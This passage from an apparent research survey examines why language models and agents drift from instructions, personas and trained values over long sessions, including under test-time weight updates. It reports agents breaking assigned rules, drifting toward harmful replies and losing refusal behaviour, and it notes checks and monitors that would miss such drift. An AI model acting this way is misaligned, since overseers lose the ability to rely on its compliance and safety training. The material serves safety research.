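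Other results are harder to explain if fading attention is the main cause of drift. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) argues that a model may state a constraint correctly and still break it in what it writes. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on outdated facts even though the current ones are in their context. These failures suggest that models have trouble applying information rather than accessing it. But they don't rule out fading attention, because asking a model about an instruction may direct its attention back to the instruction in a way that ordinary work does not.

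*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of conversations up to 50 turns long, found that models became worse at following even a single constraint set in the first turn. When the user replaced old constraints with new ones, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, so a general decline in ability over long conversations is unlikely. The recovery could be explained by attention to a constraint fading with distance, since a new constraint is close to the reply it governs. It could also be explained by models imitating their earlier violations, since the transcript contains no violations of a new constraint.

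If drift came only from steady fading, we would expect it to keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off. They compared the next-token probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, they fitted the equation

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

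If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and settles around −a/b. This level was 20.4 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6.

The effect of reminders is useful evidence, but the fitted equation does not show that anything pulls the model back, because random variation around a constant level also produces a negative b. Much of the divergence may also come from comparing two different models, whether or not either has drifted. One of the two sets of conversations lasted only eight turns, which is short for a test of steady growth.

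Performance also does not decline smoothly in much longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that broke down, but the breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was. According to the survey, compaction, which replaces older context with a summary, can also silently erase parts of that context. Losing an instruction this way differs from its influence fading, because the model can no longer attend to the instruction.

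### Persona drift in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, the most extensive recent study of persona drift, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from developers who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. At various points in a session, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A second model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

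For example, one model was asked which programming language it liked best. After filler text, it replied that it had no preferences, and after the coding session it chose Python. In a comparison of 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after the filler. An extension in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

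This complicates Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character. But they measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model may stay close to its usual persona while it fixes a bug and still answer a question about itself differently afterwards.

Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly after that. Compaction hardly changed it. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one, while filler of equal length did not. Fading attention to earlier instructions is therefore a poor explanation, because filler should dilute those instructions too. Real technical work in the context seems to change how the model answers, whatever its exact content. Ding and colleagues did not identify the internal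 cause.

Most models in the 23-model comparison read a transcript written by another model, much as in Menon and colleagues' takeover tests. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drift may be models that normally write differently picking up Claude's manner. They did not test every model on its own sessions.

The size of the shift depends on the judge. With the main judge, the average gap in the full set of sessions was 0.165 points on the three-point scale. But the five judges disagreed on the direction of the gap, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed better on which models drifted most. After an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded them they were AI assistants and showed them how to answer, nearly all models returned to the top of the scale. In a separate test of output formats, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as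 well, so the reminder may act as a general reset.

A stated preference for Python is not dangerous in itself, but Lu and colleagues found a link between drift and harmful replies. They asked models to play various roles and then made a harmful request. The further a model's first reply was from the default Assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In their simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models moved furthest from the Assistant when discussing emotional problems or their own nature.

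Lu and colleagues found little sign that this movement builds up by itself. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell between the Assistant and other personas, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. They take this to mean that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position, though the user's messages also depend on what the model has just said. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they seem to want, may contribute to drift.

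### Conflict with trained values

A model may also stop following an instruction that conflicts with something it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Each agent then handled 12 programming requests. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, from friendly tips to warnings about legal action. The study tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values, with ten runs per condition.

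The results depended strongly on which value the rule favoured. When the rule required GPT-5 mini to export user records without anonymising them, it complied almost perfectly until it read comments in favour of privacy, then broke the rule almost every time. When the rule required anonymisation and the comments favoured more useful data, it almost never broke the rule. With a rule that put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy, but it hardly drifted in the efficiency test. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, exporting records that it was required to anonymise.

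Saebo and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign of trained values. Arike and colleagues saw a similar effect while designing their emails, when an appeal to help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand to change course. But the agents in Arike's study drifted both toward profit and toward lower emissions, so trained values cannot explain all of the drift.

Some of the comments were written as orders, including a mandatory privacy notice that took effect immediately. An agent that obeyed may have assumed that a newer instruction from the legal department overrode its rule, whatever its own values were. This alternative explanation does not easily account for the asymmetry, unless the comments for privacy and security were also more convincing than those against them. Saebo and colleagues inferred the agents' values from the same behaviour that the values are supposed to explain,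 and did not measure them independently.

The increase over time is also hard to interpret because the agents encountered more hostile comments as they worked. Violations sometimes increased without any comments, as with GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 under a rule that required passwords in the source code. But a language model used to check for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases, so they may have been mistakes. Saebo and colleagues describe their causal analysis as limited.

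### Stored memories about the user

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant notes about a user affect an agent's professional work. In one of their 105 scenarios, the agent's memory records that the user skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. They checked whether it chose the "quick" validation setting instead of the "comprehensive" one.

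When given notes that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, the eight models changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. The effect persisted when three common memory systems stored and retrieved the notes. These systems often removed the personal context, so that a remark about reading habits became a general preference for speed.

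Dabas and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates show what can happen in a bad case and are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also ran an automated scan of 6,062 real tools, which flagged 10% as vulnerable. The same rewriting procedure produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

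This study has stronger evidence for a mechanism than the others, although it comes from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Dabas and colleagues found the direction in which the model's activations moved when they explicitly told it to be, for example, impatient or thrifty. Irrelevant notes about the user's private life moved the activations in the same direction, as if the notes were instructions for the task. Pushing the activations back when the model made its choice restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

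Shared vocabulary explains part of the excess drift, since a note about "quick" reading might make the word "quick" more likely. Replacing the shared words with synonyms reduced the excess drift from 0.331 to 0.237. When Dabas and colleagues gave models notes written for a different scenario, with no words in common with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of bad settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above the neutral rate of 0.07.

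The notes stayed the same in these tests. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that rewrite their own notes face a further risk, because each summary can distort the last and the errors accumulate. The paper presents no measurements of this.

### What each mechanism requires of the architecture

The last column of the table contains inferences from the designs described earlier, not measurements.

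| Finding in frozen-weight models | Proposed mechanism | What it requires of the architecture | Predicted change under test-time updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stick to a temporary goal (Arike and colleagues) or continue another agent's drift (Menon and colleagues) | Imitation of the transcript | Earlier text influences later output | Persists; stronger if updates train the model to predict the transcript, weaker if the fast weights lose its details |
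| The trace of an early prompt shrinks as text accumulates (Xiang) | Fading attention | The instruction stays available to attention and competes with later tokens | Little change with full attention; with window attention, a sharp drop when the instruction leaves the window, after which the fast weights have to preserve it |
| Models answer personal questions differently after coding work (Ding and colleagues) | Not established; real work in the context seems to change the model's manner | Recent text influences how the model presents itself | The early shift persists, and may outlast the text that caused it until the weights reset |
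| Coding agents break rules that conflict with privacy or security (Saebo and colleagues) | Conflict with trained values | Trained values stay fixed during the session | Little change if only a separate memory updates; uncertain if the updates reach weights that encode values |
| Irrelevant notes worsen tool settings (Dabas and colleagues) | Biased memories | The note is in the context when the model makes its choice | Similar while the note is in the context; may continue after the note has left it |

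Fading attention has the most demanding requirement, because it assumes the model can attend to the instruction throughout. It still applies to methods that add updates to an ordinary transformer, such as In-Place Test-Time Training, because the instruction and its cached keys stay in place. In Tandon and colleagues' 8,000-token window, with attention spread evenly, a 500-token instruction would receive about 6% of the attention just before leaving the window and none afterwards. Adherence would then depend mainly on whether later updates overwrite what the fast weights stored about the instruction, and P/(P + t) would no longer describe the decline. A reminder should still help, because it puts the instruction back in the window.

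Imitation requires much less, since any model that uses its history can repeat what is in it. It is not yet known whether training on the transcript strengthens imitation more than poor recall of the transcript's details weakens it. In Menon and colleagues' takeover test, a model that takes gradient steps on its context would train on GPT-4o mini's mistakes before making its first trade.

Some findings come from tests that may be too short for weight updates to have much effect. Most of Ding and colleagues' tests used about 30,000 characters of context, which is close to the length of the 8,000-token window. Dabas and colleagues studied single requests with five or six notes, which may allow only a few updates. If a weight-updating model drifted in these tests, the cause could well be the same as in a frozen-weight model, because the model could still attend to most of the relevant text.

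Value conflict is the hardest case to predict, because a lower drift score could mean that the model has lost a safety-relevant value. If test-time updates weakened a coding agent's trained preference for security, the agent would more reliably obey a rule to put passwords in the source code, and it would appear to drift less in Saebo and colleagues' test. With frozen weights, researchers can treat the trained values as constant and count only departures from the prompt. If the weights change during the session, they have to measure the values separately.

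## Do test-time updates memorize, and can memorization cause drift?

Memorization causes drift when a model stores particular past inputs, or its own outputs, in its weights and its later behaviour moves toward them. Suppose a coding assistant edits a file outside the payments directory, and a test-time update trains it on the transcript of that edit. If similar edits remain more likely after the transcript has left the attention window, the assistant has drifted through memorization. A frozen-weight model can also copy its earlier mistakes, but only while they are in its context.

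This kind of drift can happen only if an update stores something specific about the text and what it stores affects later choices. Researchers disagree about what key-value layers store. For end-to-end models, they have directly measured what happens when a model trains on its own output.

### The self-training loop

A model that trains on its own output can enter a loop:

1. The model produces a chunk of text with its current weights.
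2. It takes a gradient step that makes this chunk more likely.
3. The new weights make similar text more likely in the next chunk.
4. The next chunk becomes the next training example, and the cycle repeats.

The end-to-end model of Tandon and colleagues can train on its own output, because it takes a gradient step whenever the generated tokens fill a batch. Key-value layers also write generated tokens into their memory, since they process every token the same way.

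*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own output, with no gradient step. The paper distinguishes this from model collapse, where training on generated text can narrow the range of a model's outputs. In the self-training loop, the model's output influences later generations through both the context and the weights.

The loop of sampling tokens and training on them might not amplify anything. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Training on a sampled token raises its score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The model samples A 70% of the time, which raises A's score by 0.30 units, and another token 30% of the time, which lowers A's score by 0.70 units. The average change in A's score is 0.21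 − 0.21 = 0, and the same holds for B and C.

But many systems use nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. At a setting of 0.95, it would drop C and choose A about 74% of the time and B about 26%. C's score would then fall by 0.05 units per step on average, while A's would rise by 0.037 and B's by 0.013, so a rare token becomes rarer with each update. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, derive the general version of this result for very small steps in a fixed context. Even without nucleus sampling, a single run can drift, because a token the model happens to sample early becomes more likely to be sampled again.

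Tandon and colleagues briefly tested self-training. They gave their 3-billion-parameter models 8,000 tokens from a book, had them generate another 8,000, and scored the results with a separate model, Qwen-3-8B-Base. Over 512 sequences, the end-to-end model's text was easier for Qwen to predict than the full-attention model's, and about 20 samples looked reasonable on inspection. However, 8,000 tokens allow only about eight updates on the model's own text, and the scores alone cannot rule out repetition, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

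### What key-value layers store

In the usual account of key-value layers, the inner loop memorizes key-value pairs, and queries retrieve them later. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this account on image models and on a 760-million-parameter language model that used the large-chunk design from *Test-Time Training Done Right*.

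Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the layer doesn't work by memorizing pairs. If it did, fitting the pairs more closely should help, but when they took more inner-loop steps at inference, the layer fit the pairs better and the model predicted text worse. They also retrained models from scratch with the inner loop reversed, so that each step moved the fast weights away from the correct values (gradient ascent). Retraining let the other weights adapt to the reversed updates, and the language model did slightly better than the original. Replacing each token's query with its key made little difference, although a retrieval system's output should depend on the query.

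| Inner loop | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| Queries replaced by keys | 16.18 | 79.18% |
| Only the last layer of the memory updated | 15.93 | 79.63% |
| Reduced in steps to plain linear attention | 16.80 | 79.54% |

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues show that the layers are a learned form of linear attention. Sun and colleagues had proved this for a single matrix that starts at zero. The new result covers networks with several layers, as long as the last one is linear and has no bias term. We can write such a network as

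f(x) = φ(x)W

where x is a row vector, φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers and W is the final matrix. After one gradient step on a key k, with step size η and loss ℓ, the final matrix is

W₁ = W₀ + φ₀(k)ᵀg, where g = −η ∂ℓ/∂f(k)

The earlier layers may change too, so φ₀ becomes φ₁. The output for a query q is then

φ₁(q)W₁ = φ₁(q)W₀ + (φ₁(q)·φ₀(k)) g

The expression in brackets is a single number that measures how well the query matches the key, and it sets how much of g goes into the output. Linear attention does the same thing with g as the value. If the layer takes one step per input, each input adds another term:

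oₜ = φₜ₊₁(qₜ)(W₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

Momentum only changes how much weight each gᵢ gets. With the dot-product loss, g is ηv. Gradient ascent changes it to −ηv, and the rest of the network can learn to reverse the sign. According to Liu and colleagues, extra steps do harm because the rest of the network was trained with a different number of steps.

These results count against the idea that the layer works by fitting pairs accurately and looking them up. They don't rule out storage, because the formula contains a term for every past input. In the one-number memory from earlier, gradient ascent with a dot-product loss and a step size of 0.5 would store the pair k = 1, v = 1 as −0.5 instead of 0.5, and a later layer can read it by changing the sign. Such a trace is enough for memorization to cause drift.

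Both designs in the gradient-ascent experiments used a dot-product loss. With a squared loss, as in Titans, each ascent step would enlarge the error. At a step size of 0.25, the error in the one-number memory would grow by half at every repeat, reaching nearly 58 times its original size after ten repeats, unless something limited the weights. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to Titans, but they did not test it.

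Another possible reason the query made so little difference is that the model barely used the memory. Tandon and colleagues made a similar change to a key-value model, reusing the prediction for the key as the layer's output, and the test loss hardly changed. But removing the memory altogether would have raised the loss only slightly.

The same algebra applies to In-Place Test-Time Training, which adds ηvzᵀ to an existing down-projection W for each activation z and target v. For a new activation z′, the updated layer gives

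(W + η Σ vzᵀ)z′ = Wz′ + η Σ (z·z′)v

This is the original output plus linear attention over the stored pairs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-8B on monthly sets of about 528 Wikipedia articles, using questions about facts that had changed. The method retained few new facts in this test, and scores stayed within a few points of the baseline. The updates could still have stored wording or style, which the questions did not measure.

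For drift, key-value layers may therefore behave more like context than like fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can damage refusals because it changes the weights that produce them. A key-value layer does not change those weights. It adds a compressed record of the text, which disappears when the sequence resets. The record may still encourage imitation, since an earlier out-of-scope edit contributes to the output whenever a new query matches that edit. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not measure drift. They also explicitly exclude end-to-end methods.

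### Context as an implicit weight update

The conversion also works in the other direction, so the mathematical form alone can't tell us how a model will behave. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of context in a frozen transformer is equivalent to a change in its MLP weights. Suppose attention passes a vector a to the MLP without some piece of context, and a + δ with it. If W is the first matrix of the MLP, we can leave out the context and get the same result by adding

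ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ||a||²

since (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). (With residual connections, the full result also needs a change to a vector.) Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models. They calculated the changes for Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. With the changed weights and no prompt, the models' predictions almost exactly matched those of the original models with the prompt.

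By this reasoning, a frozen-weight model also "updates its weights" when it reads. But the equivalent change differs for every token, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it at each step. The stored weights never change, and nothing remains once the context is gone. A real test-time update applies to all later tokens, including those unrelated to the text it came from, until it is overwritten or reset.

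Researchers have also asked whether learning from examples in a prompt, known as in-context learning, is a form of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues construct a simplified linear-attention model with specially chosen weights, in which reading the examples is exactly equivalent to one gradient step on a least-squares loss. They also point out that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss, so being able to describe in-context learning this way is little evidence that it works by gradient descent.

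In real models, learning from context and fine-tuning have different effects. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that the order of the examples affected LLaMA-7B differently when it read them than when it trained on them, and that the two methods changed its output probabilities in different ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning and found that, overall, they generalized more flexibly from context. However, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found fine-tuning better at learning the patterns of an artificial language when the test used that same language.

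The same transcript might therefore cause different drift depending on whether a model reads it or trains on it. Training might produce a stronger but narrower habit, such as repeating one kind of edit, while reading might affect a wider range of tasks. No study has tested this for goals or values.

### What the loop does to end-to-end models

Luo and colleagues directly compared reading and training. They ran end-to-end models on streams of 128,000 tokens, each beginning with 8,000 tokens from a book, after which the models generated 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens. In the closed loop, the model kept the update from each generated chunk, while in the control it read its own text in the same way but discarded those updates. At intervals, they paused the stream and measured how well the model predicted unseen passages from the same book.

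Keeping the updates made prediction much worse. The loss, measured in nats, rose by 3.01 more than in the control at 125 million parameters, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion. An increase of 3.01 nats means that the model's probability for the correct next token falls to about a twentieth of what it was, on a geometric average, and an increase of 0.40 means that it falls to about two-thirds. The increase was smallest in the largest model, but the models had different training histories, so this does not show that the problem shrinks with size.

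The damage was small over the 16,000 tokens that Tandon and colleagues had examined, but it grew later. By the end of the closed loop, about 99% of the four-token sequences in the smallest model's text were repeats, compared with 2% in the control.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether generated text is simply bad training data. They let a frozen copy of the model write all the text while a separate copy trained on it. This removed more than 98% of the damage at both 125 and 760 million parameters. The training copy still learned from generated text after every chunk, but its updates could no longer affect the text it learned from next. Most of the harm therefore came from the model training on text that its own earlier updates had shaped.

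How far the weights moved did not predict the harm. In a related test, they moved 0.9% in the closed loop, 1.4% when a frozen copy wrote the text, and 1.8% when the model trained on real text, which improved its predictions. A monitor that raised an alarm only for large weight changes would have missed the worst case.

To separate the effect of the context from that of the weights, Luo and colleagues also saved degraded text from one stream and gave it to models that had been processing other books. At 125 million parameters, processing the text without updating the weights raised the loss by 1.61 nats, and processing it while keeping the updates raised the loss by 3.87 nats. So about 40% of the harm came through attention, which could also happen in a frozen-weight model, and the updates added the rest. At 3 billion parameters, the updates added 0.19 nats.

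Updates also became more harmful as the loop continued. In the closed loop, keeping a single update improved the model's prediction of the chunk the update came from by an average of 0.035 nats, but worsened its prediction of the next real passage by an average of 0.038. This harm grew from 0.006 nats near the start of the stream to 0.113 near the end, but stayed at around 0.004 when the model had discarded its earlier updates.

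When Luo and colleagues tested passages from late in the closed loop, training on them increased loss by a median of only 0.006 nats but a mean of 0.75. All the large increases came from four of the 24 source streams. A drift study that reports only typical behaviour could miss this kind of failure, and one with few runs might not encounter it.

Text from outside the model broke the loop if it arrived often enough. Replacing five of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real text left 87% of the harm, replacing 11 left 37%, and replacing 21 left 7%. Spacing mattered as much as quantity. With 33 real chunks, 6% of the harm remained when they were spread evenly and 60% when they were grouped into bursts. A coding assistant that regularly reads test results and user messages should therefore be safer than one that writes a long plan without interruption. This is an inference from experiments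 with books, and the output of a program the assistant wrote may be less independent of the model than a page of a novel.

The loop can also occur in a model that wasn't designed for test-time training. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, to update the down-projections in the last four layers of Qwen3-4B. At a learning rate of 0.0001, training the model on its own output raised the loss by 1.23 nats relative to the control, while training it on real text improved prediction. At a tenth of that rate, they found no clear harm. The model was already prone to repetition, with repeats making up 83% of the four-token sequences in its text even without updates.

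Other sampling settings reduced the harm. Without nucleus sampling, the smallest model's final loss was 1.45 nats above the control instead of 3.01, but it was still rising. Penalizing repeated tokens lowered the gap to 0.88.

These experiments show that training on generated text can cause lasting, harmful changes in a model's later behaviour. The measured changes were a loss of ability to predict text and extreme repetition. A model in that state would probably stop following its instructions, but it would not have adopted a different goal. It is still unknown whether the loop can strengthen a coherent unwanted habit, such as editing forbidden files, before the text breaks down.

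### Agents that train during a task

An agent's own actions can also become its training data. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that update their weights while they work on a task. The new text contains useful information when an agent makes progress, but an agent that gets stuck may train repeatedly on the actions that got it stuck.

Wang and colleagues try to prevent this with Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT). The agent has a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on top of its frozen base model. Every five steps, the agent trains the adapter on its own latest reasoning and action, the environment's latest response, or a summary of the task so far. The adapter resets when the task ends.

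The method gives less weight to repeated phrases. For each token j, it looks at the three-token sequences containing that token and counts how often each appeared in earlier training text. If f(j) is the largest count, the token's weight in the loss is

w(j) = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f(j)))

A new phrase gets full weight, a phrase that has appeared once before gets half, and one that has appeared 19 or more times gets 5%. An alternative is to skip any update whose text is too similar to that of an earlier one, but this also discards new details, such as an object's location, when they appear in a familiar sentence.

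The agents worked on 140 text-based household tasks from ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps each, and on 150 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. In the table, the ALFWorld agents train on their own reasoning and actions, and the SWE-bench Lite agents train on summaries.

| Test and model | No updates | Unweighted updates | aTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-3-12B | 22.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
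| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-9B | 35.6% | – | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-27B | 57.8% | – | 62.7% |

On ALFWorld, aTTT did better than unweighted updates in all nine combinations of model and training text, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Dropping the same number of updates at random helped less than filtering, so fewer updates could not explain the benefit. In failed tasks, unweighted updates moved the agent's output probabilities far from the base model's, with a KL divergence above 2.0, while aTTT kept the divergence below 0.5.

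In one task, an agent had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. Without updates, it kept picking up the soap and putting it down until it ran out of steps, and never went to the can. With aTTT, it took the same first eight steps, then carried the first bar to the can and finished the task in 14 steps. Wang and colleagues call the failure drift, but in this report's terms it is a loss of progress, since the agent didn't pursue a different goal or drop a safety rule. Still, the example shows that updates can counteract the kind of imitation that keeps a frozen-weight agent repeating its mistakes.

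Wang and colleagues also compared putting summaries in the prompt with training on them. Qwen3.5-9B completed 49.3% of the household tasks with the summaries in its prompt, slightly fewer than with no summaries, and 54.3% after training on them. The researchers suggest that a summary in the prompt competes for attention with the growing transcript. Training may avoid this competition, so an update could also preserve an early instruction or an early mistake.

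A rule similar to the repetition weights worked less well in the long streams of Luo and colleagues, where 54% of the harm remained. The household tasks allow at most ten updates at the default rate, and the environment responds after every action, so they may be too short and too often interrupted for the loop's worst effects to develop.

When Luo and colleagues tested agents over longer runs, unfiltered updates did more damage. In WebShop, a simulated online store, a Qwen3-4B agent bought exactly the right product in 16.0% of tasks without updates and 10.5% after training on its own actions. Training on the actions of a frozen copy raised the figure to 18.0%. But the average reward rose from 0.33 to 0.44 when the agent trained on its own actions, so whether the updates look harmful depends on the measure. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result in a text game, where an agent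 that trained on its own experience got worse at answering questions but not at progressing through the quests.

In ALFWorld, Luo and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B train on its own actions over a stream of 274 tasks. At each of two update sizes, two of the three runs ended with an agent that could not complete any of 134 unfamiliar tasks.

Settlement, a method proposed to prevent such failures, checks each update on independent evidence before keeping it. For a language model, the evidence is a passage of real text, and the model discards any update that makes the passage harder to predict. On generated streams, Settlement kept 22 of 936 updates at 125 million parameters and ended within 0.07 nats of the control. On a stream of real text, it kept 89 of 113. For the ALFWorld agent, Settlement raised success on the unfamiliar tasks to between 88% and 94%.

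Settlement protects only what its check measures. Checking a model on a passage from a novel would probably not show that an update had made it more willing to answer harmful requests, and a shopping score would not show that an agent had begun to ignore its spending limit. To catch drift, the check would have to include refusals and instructions from the current session, and Luo and colleagues did not test such a check.

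## What can a model forget when its weights change during use?

A model that updates its weights during use can forget both a user's instruction and its training to refuse harmful requests. The instruction exists only in the session, so the model forgets it once neither its attention nor its fast weights carry it. The refusal comes from training, so the model forgets it when an update changes how its weights respond to a harmful request. A frozen-weight model can also lose track of the session, but it can't forget its training in this sense because its weights don't change.

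It may be hard to tell whether a model has forgotten part of the session or lost behavior it learned in training. If the coding assistant starts editing files outside the payments directory, a developer can paste the instruction in again. If the assistant then complies, it had probably only forgotten part of the session. The developer can't run this test when the assistant answers a harmful request that it refused in the first hour, because the refusal didn't come from an instruction in the session.

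### An instruction at token 0

Suppose the first 50 tokens of a 128,000-token session contain an instruction to edit only the payments directory. A full-attention model can still attend to that instruction at the end of the session, although the instruction's influence may have faded.

In the main design of Tandon and colleagues, attention reaches back about 8,000 tokens and the model updates its weights after every 1,000 or so. The same instruction then goes through these stages:

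1. For the first 1,000 tokens, the model reads the instruction through attention and its weights don't change.
2. The first update averages the gradient over 1,000 tokens, of which the instruction supplies 5%.
3. Until about token 8,000, attention still reaches the instruction. The model makes seven more updates, on text that the instruction has helped to shape.
4. Soon after token 8,000, the instruction leaves the window, and no layer can attend to it directly.
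5. By token 128,000, the model has made 128 updates, and only the first of them included the instruction.

After the fourth stage, information about the instruction can still travel up through the layers. A token at position 8,000 can attend to the instruction and carry some information about it in its own keys and values. One layer up, a token at position 16,000 can attend to that token, and so on. Reaching token 128,000 takes 16 hops, and therefore at least 16 layers. The 24-layer model that Tandon and colleagues used for their ablations has enough layers in principle, since 24 windows of 8,000 tokens cover 192,000 tokens. But each hop passes on only part of the information, and if every hop kept half, about one part in 65,000 would arrive. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives a mathematical argument that the effective reach is about one window, however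 many layers the model has. It attributes this to dilution and to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and make the contribution of distant tokens decay exponentially.

The instruction could also survive in the fast weights. The first update trains the model to predict the instruction's words, not to obey them. It might make "payments directory" more likely to follow "edit only", for example. The next seven updates could do more to preserve obedience, because the assistant edits only payments files while the instruction is in view, and the model trains on a record of those edits. The model might then keep to payments files after the instruction is out of view. This is an inference from how the updates work, as Tandon and colleagues did not track an instruction through a session.

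### How much exact detail survives

They did test exact recall, using a pass-key task. The table gives the results for texts of different lengths, and its last column is the share of each text that fits in the 8,000-token window.

| Context length | Full attention | Window attention, no updates | End-to-end test-time training | Share of text in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
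| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% | 12.5% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% | 6.25% |

Both window models find the pass-key about as often as we would expect if it were placed at random in the text and they could find it only inside the window. Neither the stacked layers nor the weight updates appear to have preserved the key once it left the window. An instruction at token 0 is in the worst position, because in a long session it is always outside the window.

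Results were similar on the harder tests. At 128,000 tokens, full attention retrieved a hidden number 86% of the time, compared with 5% for end-to-end training. For a long random identifier, the scores were 64% and 3%. Full attention also scored 64% on the identifier at 8,000 tokens, so its errors on that test probably come from the difficulty of copying a long string and have little to do with distance.

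A few full-attention layers improve recall considerably. Tandon and colleagues also tested a model without test-time updates that had one full-attention layer for every five window-attention layers. It retrieved the pass-key 69% of the time at 64,000 tokens, about five times as often as the models with only window attention. Its score fell to 21% at 128,000 tokens.

The 6% doesn't measure how likely a model is to still follow an instruction. A pass-key is unrelated to the text around it, and Tandon and colleagues expect compression to leave out such details. An instruction that affects every edit helps predict later text, so the updates are more likely to preserve some trace of it. Exact limits are probably easier to lose. The assistant might retain that it works on payments code but lose the name of the one subfolder it must never touch.

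Fast weights can also hold exact details in some designs, as the Titans memory module did in needle tests with smaller models and shorter texts. When a method adds updates to an ordinary transformer with full attention, as *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* does, the model can still read the instruction throughout. At 4,000 tokens, that paper's version of Qwen3-4B scored 89.7% on RULER, compared with 93.2% for the released model. The test-time updates probably didn't cause this apparent small loss of recall, because the same amount of extra training without them gave 88.3%.

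### Forgetting what training taught

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, describe catastrophic forgetting as the tendency of models to lose existing abilities when they train on new tasks. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things. Suppose a model computes two scores from the same pair of weights w. The refusal score is w·a, with a = (1, 0), and the model refuses when this score is positive. The score for an unrelated task is w·b, with b = (0.8, 0.6). The smallest change to w that lowers the task score by 1 is to subtract b, which also lowers the refusal score by 0.8. If the refusal score was 0.5, it is now −0.3, and the model complies, even though the training did not involve refusals. If a and b were at right angles, the refusal score would not have changed.

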